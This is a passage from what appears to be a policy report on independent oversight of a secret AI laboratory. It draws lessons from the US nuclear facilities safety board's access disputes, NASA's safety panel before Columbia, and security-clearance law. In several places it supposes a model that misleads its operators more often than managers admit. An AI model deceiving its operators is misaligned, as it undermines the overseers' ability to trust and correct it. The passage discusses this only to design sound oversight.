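The most important exclusion from the Board's oversight is the safety of atomic weapons. According to the Board, Congress meant it to oversee the plants where workers assemble and dismantle weapons, but not the weapons' design or their safety in military use. The Board is still entitled to any weapons information it needs for its job. An AI law with a similar exclusion might let reviewers examine a laboratory's computers and procedures but not judge the model, which would defeat much of the purpose of the review.

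### A rejected warning about tritium

The Savannah River Site in South Carolina shows what happens when a Secretary rejects a Board recommendation. The site handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the power of nuclear weapons. About half of it decays every 12 years, so the department has to keep replenishing the stockpile.

In 2019 the Board issued Recommendation 2019-2, on the safety of the tritium facilities. It was concerned that a severe accident, such as a fire started by an earthquake, could expose people working nearby to significant doses of radiation. The department rejected the recommendation.

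The Board then used a less formal power, the reporting requirement, in which it sends a letter telling the department to report on a subject by a set date. On 4 October 2023 it asked the department for an annual report and briefing on its progress in upgrading safety systems and completing its analyses. The department was therefore making some improvements without having accepted the recommendation, though this doesn't prove that the Board's warning caused them.

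The report due on 4 April 2026 did not arrive. The Board complained to Energy Secretary Chris Wright on 29 April, asked for a reply by 30 May and got none. It told Congress on 10 July. Seven years after its warning, the Board lacked a current account of how well the department was protecting the workers.

The department can also take years to carry out a recommendation it has accepted. In 2012 the Board recommended that the department decontaminate another Savannah River building, and the Board's records list a 2025 vote on closing that recommendation. In July 2026 the department still had not finished work it had promised in response to a 2020 recommendation about its nuclear safety rules.

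### What the recommendations achieved

The Board has issued roughly 60 formal recommendations, about half of them before 1995. It issued the latest in January 2024, after finding that Los Alamos had not analysed some possible accidents when moving radioactive material around the site, such as a vehicle going over a steep cliff. The Board might be issuing fewer recommendations because the department has dealt with the worst hazards, or because the Board has become less effective. It also relies more on its other powers. In the 2024 fiscal year it sent 20 letters with technical reports attached, and half of the letters required the department to respond.

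Auditors have mostly examined the Board's management, which reveals little about how much safer it made the plants. In 2018 the National Academy of Public Administration and the Board's inspector general both blamed its declining effectiveness mainly on hostility among its members. The staff's engagement and satisfaction score rose from about 39 out of 100 in 2017 to 70 in 2024. By mid-2025 the Board had fully addressed 36 of 41 management recommendations from GAO, the Academy and the inspector general. GAO also concluded that the statute gives the Board's advice considerable weight, but it did not estimate how many accidents the Board had prevented, which would be very hard to do because serious accidents are rare.

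In *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction*, the Seattle Times reporter Malone describes a case at Hanford in Washington state, where whistleblowers said the design of a waste treatment plant was unsafe. The Board's technical staff verified their warnings, Congress held hearings, and the Board's intervention in 2010 and 2011 led to design changes. The contractors denied the Justice Department's allegations of illegal lobbying and defective equipment but paid $125 million to settle them in 2016.

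The Hanford staff knew about the fault before the Board did, and employees of a secret AI laboratory would probably also learn of faults before an outside reviewer. The Hanford staff needed someone outside the project whom Congress would believe and who had the expertise and access to check their claims. The Board was well suited to that job even though it couldn't order changes.

### Order 140.1 and the argument over access

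In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which replaced an older order about how its employees should deal with the Board. The new order limited the Board's contact with contractors and its access to draft documents, and let the department decide what access was appropriate. ProPublica's *Nuclear safety board slams Energy Department plan to weaken oversight* (2018) reported that the order could also remove 71 per cent of the buildings from the Board's jurisdiction. Those buildings held dangerous materials but, in the department's view, posed no risk to people outside the sites.

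The Board's members objected that this left out the workers. Half of the Board's 41 technical reports had dealt explicitly with worker safety. The Board's staff also thought the order would end oversight of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, where the department buries nuclear waste. An official of the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) replied that members would keep some access to the lower-risk buildings. The deputy secretary gave further assurances at a public hearing but did not convince the Board, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites*.

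The department made its case more fully in the memo of March 2026, which returned to several of the order's positions. The department argued that the Board is an advisory body whose authority covers only the safety standards now in force, so officials should not send it drafts or records of their internal deliberations, which executive privilege may protect. The department must also guard secrets and run many activities unrelated to the Board, and some of its field offices felt that the Board's staff had asked for too much.

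The argument about drafts has some merit, because officials may be less candid if outsiders read their early ideas. The Atomic Energy Commission made a similar argument in 1956 about the warning letter on the Fermi reactor. But a reviewer who sees only finished rules must persuade the department to reverse a decision, which is usually harder than influencing a draft.

Congress sided with the Board in the defence authorisation act for 2020. Under the amended law, the Secretary may refuse information only to a person who lacks the right clearance or does not need it for their duties. The department must give access to a building regardless of the hazard category it has assigned. If it refuses a written request, it must say so in writing, and the Board reports these refusals to Congress twice a year. The act also barred the Board from publishing protected information about the department's deliberations,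 which implies that the Board is entitled to see it. GAO found in 2020 that the department had wrongly claimed the right to decide what the Board needed.

The department replaced its order with a new version, 140.1A, which acknowledged the Board's right to see deliberative information, but the two agencies still disagreed about what parts of it meant. Congress told them to settle their working relationship in writing, and they signed an agreement in February 2022 and a supplement that June. This seems to have worked for several years. Exchange Monitor's *DOE green-lighted DNFSB access to nuclear sites in first half of 2022* (2022) reported no refusals in those six months, and DNFSB (2025) told Congress there were none in the first half of 2025.

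### The refusals of 2026

The problem returned in October 2025, when more of the Board staff's requests began to go unanswered. In January, DNFSB (2026) told Congress that the Secretary had not formally refused any request but that answers were arriving late. Under the March memo, site managers who thought a request might be outside the Board's authority were to withhold the information and ask headquarters.

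In its next report to Congress, in July, the Board counted eight explicit refusals in six months and called its difficulties with access "the most significant in its history" (DNFSB, 2026). The NNSA had removed the Board's staff from a regular safety call with its sites. At the Nevada site, the Board lost access to meetings and schedules for subcritical experiments, which use explosives to test plutonium without starting a self-sustaining nuclear reaction.

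Two cases at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons, seem especially serious. In the first, the Board's staff asked for 33 documents so they could review the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives, because a stray current could be dangerous. On 11 March the NNSA paused its cooperation while it considered whether the review was within the Board's jurisdiction, and the Board could not finish its review. In the second, the NNSA approved two permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety rules, then refused to show the Board its own experts' technical reviews because they were "intended strictly for internal purposes".

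The department justified its eight refusals by saying that a meeting was only for NNSA staff and contractors, that papers were "pre-decisional", or that a schedule went beyond the Board's mission. It never said that the Board's staff lacked a clearance. Clearances alone therefore cannot give an AI reviewer access to a secret laboratory, even when a statute requires officials to cooperate.

In a letter of 29 April, DNFSB (2026) argued that the memo broke the law. The memo relied on a sentence that excludes weapons safety from the Board's functions, but left out the next one, which gives the Board access to any weapons information it needs. The Board also has the better argument about drafts, since Congress legislated on that dispute. The department is right that the Board's jurisdiction has limits, but the memo lets the department decide where they are, and therefore what the Board can see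 when reviewing the department's work.

Officials continued to talk to the Board's staff. In April the staff inspected facilities in Nevada and met the field office's lawyer to discuss the refusals, according to DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026). But on 23 November, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site* that the Board still could not see everything it wanted in Nevada.

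The public lost access too. For years the Board had posted its inspectors' weekly and monthly reports on its website. It stopped in the summer of 2026 while it worked with the department on how to review documents for sensitive information, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. The department may have had a legitimate security concern, but the pause came just as the Board was telling Congress about its own loss of access.

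### A board of one

The Board needs three members for a quorum, the minimum for formal decisions, and has not had its full five members since 2017. It was first without a quorum from October 2023 to July 2024, and lost it again at the end of January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. Her successor as acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left on 18 October 2025 at the end of his second term. Patricia Lee has been the only member since, and her term runs until October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025).

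Congress unintentionally contributed to this. The same 2020 act that protected the Board's access also stopped members from staying on after their terms ended, except to preserve a quorum. Board officials told GAO that the aim was to remove members who had not worked well with their colleagues. Summers could not use the exception, because there was no longer a quorum to preserve.

Replacing members is slow. DNFSB's *Press Releases* show that President Biden announced in February 2023 that he intended to nominate Lee, but the Senate did not confirm her until July 2024. Each five-year term starts when the previous one for that seat ends, even if the seat is empty, so Lee had lost almost two years of hers by the time she was sworn in. The Board sent the Trump White House a list of possible nominees, and the White House said in autumn 2025 that it was interviewing candidates. By that November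 it had sent none to the Senate, according to NRC OIG's *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Board share an inspector general.

The Board can still issue formal recommendations during its first year without a quorum, as it did for Los Alamos in January 2024, about three months into the first gap. After a year, it can give only non-binding advice. A later gap reached that limit on 31 January 2026, so the Board can no longer issue formal recommendations or hold hearings. This also makes it hard to use its subpoena power when the department refuses requests. Leaving seats empty was enough to cause this, though a president can also try to remove members of such a board.

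The staff have kept working. Before he left, Summers delegated some of his powers to senior officials, including the power to issue reporting requirements. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) describes the Board's review of the plutonium building at Los Alamos, published earlier that October. The Board concluded that the department was putting new production capacity ahead of safety improvements, and that parts of the department's safety case rested on assumptions nobody could technically verify.

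The Board's inspectors also stayed at work when a government shutdown sent most of the NNSA's federal employees home. Contractors continued to handle nuclear materials and weapons, and some did significant work with little daily federal oversight. In an April 2026 letter, DNFSB (2026) advised the department to keep enough of its own safety staff at work in any future shutdown. The advice was useful and came from people who had seen the problem firsthand, but only Lee signed the letter, and the Secretary did not have to answer it.

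The department has been inconsistent about whether the missing members matter. In 2025 its officials told GAO that the state of the Board did not affect their daily dealings with it. By April 2026, some officials were citing the lack of a quorum as a reason for not answering its requests. The Board replied that the law requires the department to cooperate whether or not the Board has a quorum.

It is not clear that the plants have become more dangerous as a result. Allison Bawden of GAO told the Seattle Times in October 2025 that the agency had seen no evidence of declining safety during the Board's time without a quorum. But nine months is a short time to look for rare accidents, and the largest refusals came later. *DOE's Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026), by the campaign group Savannah River Site Watch, quotes an August 2026 article in which the newspaper reported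 that the Board still had one member while weapons production was speeding up. The group later reported a fire with a radioactive release at the Savannah River National Laboratory on 28 October, and said the Board had warned about fire suppression there. It has not shown that following the warning would have prevented the release.

### The Board's record and the problem of AI

By law, the Board has better access than JASON, because its access does not depend on a sponsor's question. The events of 2026 show how heavily that access depends on officials expecting consequences if they withhold it. The Atomic Energy Commission needed the Joint Committee's approval for money and new laws, but the Energy Department needs nothing comparable from the Board. If the department ignores the law, the Board can complain to Congress, but by late 2026 its complaints had not restored its access.

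Its authority has the same weakness. Nothing in the statute stops the work when an answer is late, so the power to compel one may not justify the Board's apparent place in the middle of the scale. A law for AI could fix this by barring a laboratory from starting the next stage of training until the responsible official had replied. Officials could then no longer gain time by staying silent, though reviewers would still lack a general power to halt the work.

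The Board's greatest strength is probably its competence, since its permanent engineers know particular buildings well. It is also fairly independent of the department, because Congress funds it separately and it chooses its own subjects. Its reporting was excellent until the summer of 2026. The public could read weekly accounts of safety at plants that handle some of the country's most closely guarded secrets, which suggests that a secret AI laboratory could tolerate regular unclassified reports too. The agency has lasted 38 years, but Congress did less to keep its seats filled than to keep it in existence. If members had been allowed to serve until their successors arrived, Summers would have kept his seat, but the Board would still have lacked a quorum.

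Even a fully staffed board would find AI harder to review than nuclear facilities, because nuclear reviewers have agreed standards to apply. At Los Alamos, the department's rules required contractors to identify the accidents that could happen during transport, so the Board could point to accidents they had missed. At a planned plutonium plant at Savannah River, designers assumed workers would notice a spill or fire with their own senses and leave before they received any radiation. The Board's staff could compare this with the department's other plutonium plants, which used different assumptions. Reviewers of a frontier model have much less to compare it with, and OpenAI has said standards for embedded evaluation don't yet exist.

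Those nuclear standards are less secure than they were. In August 2026 the department announced that it had revised 46 of its operating directives and cancelled four under its Project Velocity initiative. In November, members of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the department's acting inspector general to investigate whether the changes had weakened safety. The Board had spent months asking to see drafts of the department's new safety rules. A secret AI programme that wrote its own standards could loosen them in the same way, and its reviewers might then find that it complied with every rule.

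Nuclear plants also change slowly. A building's safety fault in January will often still be there in June, so the Board can work with a procedure that takes 165 days to produce a plan. An AI developer could train, replace and retire a model in that time. After an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, AI reviewers would need answers within days, and a short statutory deadline would help only if they were already inside the laboratory and had seen the evidence.

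Finally, nuclear engineering is a settled discipline. Engineers can calculate how much plutonium a container can safely hold and how thick a shield must be, and two competent teams will usually reach similar answers. But nobody can yet calculate whether a training method will produce a model that misleads its operators. If AI reviewers recommended a pause, the laboratory's director could often truthfully reply that experts disagree. The director would have given a reason, as the law required, but Congress and the public would have no agreed way to judge whether it was a good one.

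## Reporting beyond the programme: NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel

NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel can't halt a launch, and the statute that created it sets no deadline for responding to its advice. Its influence depends on who hears that advice. The panel reports to NASA's head, Congress and the public, so its history is a good test of how much a reviewer can achieve just by having its advice heard.

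### Three audiences

The head of a programme can correct a fault faster than anyone else, but also has the strongest reasons to play it down. Legislators are slower and usually know less, but they control funding and write the law. The public can't correct anything directly, but it can embarrass officials, and it includes outside experts who may notice that the reviewers are wrong.

Suppose reviewers find that the secret laboratory's model misleads its operators more often than the managers admit. If only the director reads the report, he or she may fix the problem quickly or do nothing. If a congressional committee also gets a copy, the director must expect questions about it at the next budget hearing. If the reviewers can publish, an academic might point out a flaw in their test, and a company that trains its models similarly might look for the same behaviour.

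### The panel's origin and design

NASA had no central safety organisation when the Apollo 1 capsule caught fire during a ground test in January 1967. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a "loose federation" in which contractors and project offices managed their own risks. After the fire, Congress told NASA to set up separate safety offices and created the panel to review the agency's work independently.

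NASA's web page *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)* lists the panel's legal duties. Members review the safety studies and operations plans that NASA refers to them. They advise Congress and NASA's Administrator on the hazards of facilities and operations, the adequacy of safety standards, and the agency's management and culture. They also visit NASA centres and contractors' sites and choose a few pieces of hardware or software to assess, which gives them more control over their agenda than JASON has.

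The Administrator has considerable control over the panel. Under the U.S. Code's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel* (2019), the Administrator appoints up to nine members for six-year terms, and up to four may be NASA employees. The members choose their own chair. In a charter that replaced one from May 2003, NASA estimated that the panel would cost $555,000 a year, including the equivalent of three full-time staff. The money came from NASA's headquarters safety office, which is part of what the panel reviews. The charter lasted two years, after which the Administrator could renew it.

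Federal law on advisory committees requires NASA to announce the panel's meetings. The panel normally holds a public meeting each quarter, and NASA has posted the minutes of many. The panel's main product is a public annual report.

### The warnings before *Columbia*

In 1996 NASA began handing most of the work of running the space shuttles to a single contractor. The panel reviewed the change that November and initially concluded that it had not created unacceptable risks. The accident investigators later wrote that these "passing grades proved temporary". Three years after the panel's review, following several close calls, a different team of reviewers warned NASA that cost-cutting was weakening the shuttle programme's control of risk.

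In September 2001 the panel's chair, Richard Blomberg, told senators that NASA's planning and investment did not match the future risks of the ageing shuttle (*Statement of Mr. Richard D. Blomberg*, 2001). He went further before a House subcommittee on 18 April 2002, just after his term ended, saying that he was more concerned about the shuttle's safety than at any time in his almost 15 years on the panel (*Statement of Richard Blomberg, Former Chair, Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*).

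Blomberg explained that NASA was postponing upgrades and repairs to pay for current flights. Some test equipment still used vacuum tubes. A fuel line weld on a launch platform built for Apollo had recently failed after many years without inspection. The panel had concluded that current and proposed budgets were too small to keep risk from rising. NASA officials told the subcommittee that safety was their top priority, according to *Congress criticizes NASA on shuttle safety* (2002).

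Yet Blomberg said that safety had not been compromised so far. He told the subcommittee that his concern was "not for the present flight or the next or perhaps the one after that".

NASA also removed five of the panel's nine members and two consultants before the accident, according to Dawn's *Dissenting aides were sacked by Nasa*, which summarises a New York Times report. The panel had warned of safety troubles unless the shuttle budget rose. Bernard Kauderer, a retired admiral, was so upset by the removals that he resigned. Some of those involved thought NASA wanted to suppress their criticism. NASA admitted forcing them out, but said it had changed the panel's charter to bring in younger and more skilled people. Both explanations could be true, and outsiders had no good way to tell. This is a strong reason not to let the head of an agency choose its outside reviewers.

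### The accident and the resignations

*Columbia* broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and damaged the wing's protection against the heat of re-entry. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and had hit a booster rocket two flights earlier. NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for images of *Columbia* in orbit, which might have shown that the shuttle was in danger, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove the danger without them.

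A week later, Blomberg said in NPR's *Prediction of Shuttle Problems Came True* (2003) that he had not expected disaster so soon. In late March the panel issued its report for 2002, which it had written before the accident. The Los Angeles Times (2003) noted that the 106-page report warned of cracks, leaks and other signs of ageing but did not mention foam debris.

The accident investigators published their findings that August. They said the panel lacked influence, and members of the Senate Appropriations Committee said it had failed to spot signs of danger, according to CBS News' *NASA Safety Panel Members Quit*. On 22 September all nine members and both consultants resigned. *NASA safety panel members resign* (2003) reported that one member called this the "honorable thing" because it gave the Administrator, Sean O'Keefe, a freer hand to restructure the panel. Shirley McCarty, by then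 the chair, expressed frustration that NASA had not been receptive to the panel's proposals for a crew escape system and for safety officers who did not report to the managers of a flight.

O'Keefe named nine new members in November. None worked for NASA or its major contractors, and one had served on the accident investigation, according to *NASA reconstitutes safety panel* (2003). Congress changed the panel's mandate in the NASA Authorization Act of 2005. The panel had submitted its *Annual Report for calendar year 2002* to O'Keefe, and its chairs had spoken to Congress when committees invited them. The Act required the panel to report annually to Congress as well as to the Administrator, and to evaluate NASA's safety culture and its compliance with the investigators' recommendations.

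### Did the panel miss the danger?

The senators thought the panel had failed to see the danger, while its members thought NASA had failed to listen. Both were partly right.

The panel did see that NASA was running the shuttle programme down. In *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the investigators found that the programme's budget had lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade and that uncertainty about the shuttle's retirement had delayed safety upgrades. Blomberg had told Congress much the same. NASA followed some of this advice. It decided to keep the shuttle in service for longer, which made long-term planning easier, and the panel welcomed the decision in its report for 2002.

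But the panel missed the foam, and its main proposals, the safety upgrades Blomberg wanted, might not have prevented the loss of *Columbia*. NASA had planned these upgrades and then deferred or rejected most of them. The upgrades covered the engines, tyres, cockpit electronics and power units, among other things, and the only one for the external tank concerned its welds.

The panel also misjudged the agency's culture. Blomberg told the House subcommittee that he had never seen an operation as safety-conscious as NASA's human spaceflight programmes. Sixteen months later the investigators called NASA's safety culture reactive and complacent.

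Outsiders who met only a few times a year would have found the foam problem hard to spot. NASA entered a foam strike in its main problem database only if officials had declared it an "in-flight anomaly", so the database did not show the full trend. Managers also shortened and simplified warnings as they passed them up, so reviewers who relied on briefings would have received the same simplified account. A panel reviewing AI development could likewise miss a trend if a laboratory showed it only the alarms that managers had already judged serious, which is one reason to give reviewers the raw monitoring logs.

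### Technical authority

The investigators' main remedy was a change inside NASA to technical authority, the right of engineers to overrule a programme on safety. In 2003 the shuttle programme controlled its own schedule and costs, and also granted the waivers that let it fly without meeting a technical requirement. NASA's list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. NASA's safety offices depended largely on the programme for money, so they were badly placed to object.

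The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent engineering authority with the sole power to grant waivers. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

Two of the investigators' models came from military work. The Navy's nuclear propulsion programme keeps technical authority separate from programme management and encourages staff to air minority opinions. It had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, an FFRDC, reviews each Air Force launch from the design stage onward, then sends a formal letter verifying that the vehicle is ready. The investigators credited this process with reducing errors and reported a failure rate of 2.9 per cent, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. The comparison is only suggestive, because the rockets and their customers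 may have differed in other ways.

In its report for 2025, the panel set out four principles for technical authority, which Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) lists as independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards across programmes, adequate resources, and lasting support from leaders. The panel worried that changes of leadership, staff losses and uncertain budgets were making it harder for NASA to oversee its contractors. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reported that budget cuts would leave the agency with its smallest staff since 1960.

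A secret AI laboratory could adopt all four principles. Its safety engineers might have the right to stop a training run or to refuse the model access to a new system. An outside panel could then check who paid those engineers, how often they had used that right and whether anyone had overruled them. These checks would take much less computing power than testing the model, but they would not replace the tests.

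### The 2025 report and Artemis III

NASA released the panel's 2025 report on 25 February 2026. Its harshest finding concerned Artemis III, then planned as the first crewed Moon landing since 1972. The panel judged the mission high-risk because it combined too many things that nobody had done before, including using new spacesuits, landing near the lunar south pole, and relying on a version of SpaceX's Starship that would have to refuel in space.

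SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of "High Risk" for Artemis III* quotes the panel's view that having the lander ready within the next few years was "probably not achievable". The panel also doubted that a vehicle six times as tall as it was wide could safely land on rough, poorly lit ground. It recommended that NASA re-examine the mission's objectives and design, reconsider how it buys human spaceflight systems, and promptly declare mishaps and serious close calls.

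NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman welcomed the report and said it added urgency to changes the agency was already making. NASA had classified the troubled test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. It soon announced that the landing would move from Artemis III to Artemis IV, with a target of 2028, according to *NASA's own safety watchdog says Moon landing plan is too risky* (2026).

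This is what the panel wanted, but Isaacman's comment makes it hard to know how much the panel influenced it. The panel had raised the same concern in its report for 2023, according to ISS Tracker's *NASA safety panel recommends review of Artemis plans*, so NASA took about two years to act on it. The response from Congress was milder. Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, thanked the panel and said safety must remain a high priority, but he promised no specific action.

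### The argument that secret review cannot work

A cleared adviser to a secret programme may have some leverage even without power. The argument that it has none assumes that an adviser without power must rely on publicity and that secrets cannot be published. Both premises need qualifying, though the argument is appealing, particularly to anyone who has read about JASON's unpublished reports.

Officials listen to advisers for reasons other than publicity, so the conclusion does not follow. JASON's 1995 study of nuclear testing influenced policy largely because the government wanted an answer it could trust. The Aerospace Corporation's letters matter because the Air Force has made them part of its launch process. Publicity may also fail. Blomberg gave his warnings in open hearings, and most of the upgrades still did not happen.

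But in the cases that worked, the client wanted the advice. The premise is more plausible when the advice is unwelcome and the programme is in a hurry, as a secret AI project probably would be. An adviser who can only write to the director of such a project may well have no leverage.

A safety finding about a secret programme may contain very few secrets that would prevent its publication. If Artemis III had been a secret mission, the panel could still have told the public that the next flight attempted too many things for the first time. The nuclear safety board published the unclassified parts of its recommendations on weapons plants for decades. Reviewers of a secret AI laboratory could announce that a model had misled its operators and that the laboratory planned to continue training it. A rival would learn little from this about how to build the model, but might learn of a weakness to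 attack.

Officials decide what is classified, so they may remove the embarrassing parts of a public summary along with the dangerous ones. They could not allow any summary of a programme whose existence was secret. Readers would also have to trust the reviewers' judgement, whereas any engineer can work out whether a tall, narrow lander is likely to fall over.

Closed reports to legislators avoid some of these problems. Congress could give a cleared panel almost the same mandate that it gave NASA's panel in 2005, with a classified annual report to the committees that oversee the laboratory. The few legislators who read it would have power over the programme, but they could not discuss it with voters, outside experts or most of their colleagues. A committee chairman who ignored the report would face no political consequences, and Babin's reply shows how little Congress may do even when a report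 is public.

Congress's control of the budget would give legislators a reason to read the panel's report and the laboratory a reason to answer it. The same control helped make the Atomic Energy Commission listen to the Joint Committee. Congress could withhold money for the next large training run until the committees had the director's response, which would give the panel leverage without requiring it to say anything in public.

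A general funding cut would be a worse tool, because a laboratory short of money might cut its safety staff first. The *Columbia* investigators were not convinced that Congress and the White House had given NASA enough money to fly safely.

The argument therefore fails against a cleared adviser who reports to legislators who control the budget. It does identify a remaining problem, however, because neither closed reports nor control of the budget would let the public check the adviser as well as the programme. The panel published its reassuring review of the shuttle contract in 1996, so anyone could compare it with later events. A secret panel might give a laboratory favourable reviews for years, and few people would be able to object.

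Secrecy could help reviewers protect whistleblowers. In September 2003 Keith Cowing, a former NASA employee who runs the website NASA Watch (2003), complained that overseers could not offer whistleblowers privacy if the information became a public record. Employees of a secret laboratory might speak more freely to reviewers who could keep their names out of any published report.

### The panel by the six tests

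The panel has broad access in practice, since its members watch NASA at work and talk to its employees and contractors. But the statute that sets out its duties does not give it the power to demand documents or testimony, so it depends on NASA's cooperation. That would be a serious weakness in a secret laboratory, where a manager could refuse a reviewer access by saying they had no need to know.

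The panel has had competent members, including engineers, scientists, military officers and former aerospace executives. The current chair, Susan Helms, is a retired Air Force general and former astronaut. The *Columbia* case shows that a panel with such experience can still miss a critical fault. Independence is a bigger problem, because the Administrator appoints the members and NASA pays for their work. The panel also has no authority to stop NASA's work.

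The panel's best quality is its reporting. By law it reports directly to Congress, and the public can read the same report. The panel has also lasted 58 years and survived the resignation of all its members, although the NASA Administrator can appoint replacements, which makes it easier to preserve than a body that has to stay independent.

A classified programme could keep much of this design, including the annual deadline, the report to Congress and the members' freedom to choose subjects. It would lose most of the value of the public meetings, because agencies can close meetings that deal with classified matters. The duty to judge management and culture would be especially easy to keep, since reviewers can often describe how managers behave without revealing what the programme is building. *Columbia*'s managers made engineers prove that the shuttle was in danger when they should have demanded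 proof that it was safe. If managers at a secret laboratory did the same, reviewers could say so in an unclassified report.

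## Whether a reviewer can be independent of the government that clears it

Before the *Columbia* accident, NASA forced out most of its safety panel by changing the panel's charter. The head of a secret AI programme might have an easier way to get rid of a critic, because a reviewer who loses a security clearance can no longer see anything to criticise. The objection to cleared review runs like this:

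1. Nobody can review a secret programme without a clearance.
2. The executive branch grants clearances and can withdraw them.
3. Courts rarely overturn its decision.
4. The programme under review belongs to the executive branch.
5. So the reviewed party can remove its reviewer.

The premises are mostly true, but the conclusion depends on the executive branch acting as one person. The director of a secret laboratory in the Energy Department could not normally cancel a clearance that the Pentagon had granted, although a president could order both departments to cancel it. The objection is therefore much stronger for a reviewer whom the President wants removed than for one who has only annoyed a laboratory director.

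### *Egan* and its limits

Thomas Egan was a labourer at a naval base in Washington state that serviced Trident nuclear missile submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record, his failure to disclose two earlier convictions and his past drinking. Every job at the base required a clearance, so the Navy dismissed him. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals.

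In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), Justice Blackmun wrote for the Supreme Court that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not examine the Navy's reasons for denying Egan a security clearance. The board could check only such things as whether the Navy had in fact denied it and whether Egan could have moved to a less sensitive job. Blackmun reasoned that the President's power over secrets comes mainly from the role of commander in chief and exists whether or not Congress grants it. He added that nobody has a "right" to a clearance, and that a clearance is a prediction about someone's behaviour, which an outside body without the relevant expertise cannot sensibly review.

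The holding in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* was narrower than the opinion's language. The Court decided only what one statute allowed one administrative board to do, and Justice Blackmun wrote that courts were reluctant to intrude on national security "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Justice White dissented, joined by two colleagues, because he thought the civil service laws already gave dismissed employees a hearing into the underlying reasons. Later that year, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims.

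Lower courts have tended to read *Egan* broadly. The FBI revoked Jason Lee's clearance after he failed polygraph tests, then fired him. He alleged discrimination and retaliation for protected speech. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), Judge Katsas wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington, which held that judges could not hear even his constitutional claims. A Stanford Law Review essay in the symposium *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II* argues that this removed the safeguard that *Egan* and *Webster* had left against an overreaching president.

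But Katsas limited the holding to cases where Congress has not restricted the President's power over clearances. Congress could try to restrict that power for AI reviewers, but it would need to do so very clearly.

Two rulings from April 2026 show that courts are still defining how far they can review clearance decisions. *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the Seventh Circuit ruled against the worker but called *Egan* a "nonjurisdictional limit" on review, meaning it restricts what judges may decide without removing their power to hear the case. *9th Circ. Says Security Officer's Firing OK For Court Review* (Elletson, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit let a jury consider the dismissal of a security officer at a nuclear facility because his employer had revoked a fitness-for-duty certificate, not a clearance.

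### Legislators and their staff

Members of Congress are the main exception to the first premise, since their office gives them access to secrets without a clearance investigation. The Constitution also protects what they say in official proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. The Senate could have disciplined him, but prosecutors could not charge him for the reading.

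Congressional staff need security clearances, although members of Congress do not. Executive agencies investigate staff much as they investigate other applicants, and can refuse or revoke their clearances. Staff would do most of the technical reading in an AI review, so a president who could not revoke a committee chairman's access might still remove the only engineer who understood the training records. Officials can also decline to brief members, who must then try to get the information through subpoenas and their control of budgets.

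### The General Advisory Committee and Robert Oppenheimer

Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, is the best-known American adviser to lose a clearance after giving unwelcome advice. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) a General Advisory Committee of nine presidentially appointed civilians, and Oppenheimer was its first chairman.

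In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the committee considered whether the United States should start a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight members present advised against it, though they thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a bomb within five years. They expected the work to use up reactor capacity that could make material for ordinary atomic bombs, and they saw the new bomb chiefly as a means of killing civilians. Six members wrote that the country should never build it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned it just as strongly, but proposed first asking other nations to join a pledge against it.

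The AEC's five commissioners also opposed a crash programme, by three votes to two, with Lewis Strauss in the minority. On 31 January 1950 President Truman sided with the minority and ordered the work to go ahead. He was entitled to do so because the committee only gave advice. Oppenheimer stayed on as chairman until 1952, when Rabi succeeded him.

By late 1953 Eisenhower was president and Strauss chaired the AEC. William Borden, who had recently run the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The AEC suspended Oppenheimer's clearance that December and sent him a list of charges. Most of the charges concerned his communist friends and relatives, and the false story he had told security officers in 1943 about an attempt to get secrets for the Soviet Union, but the list also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

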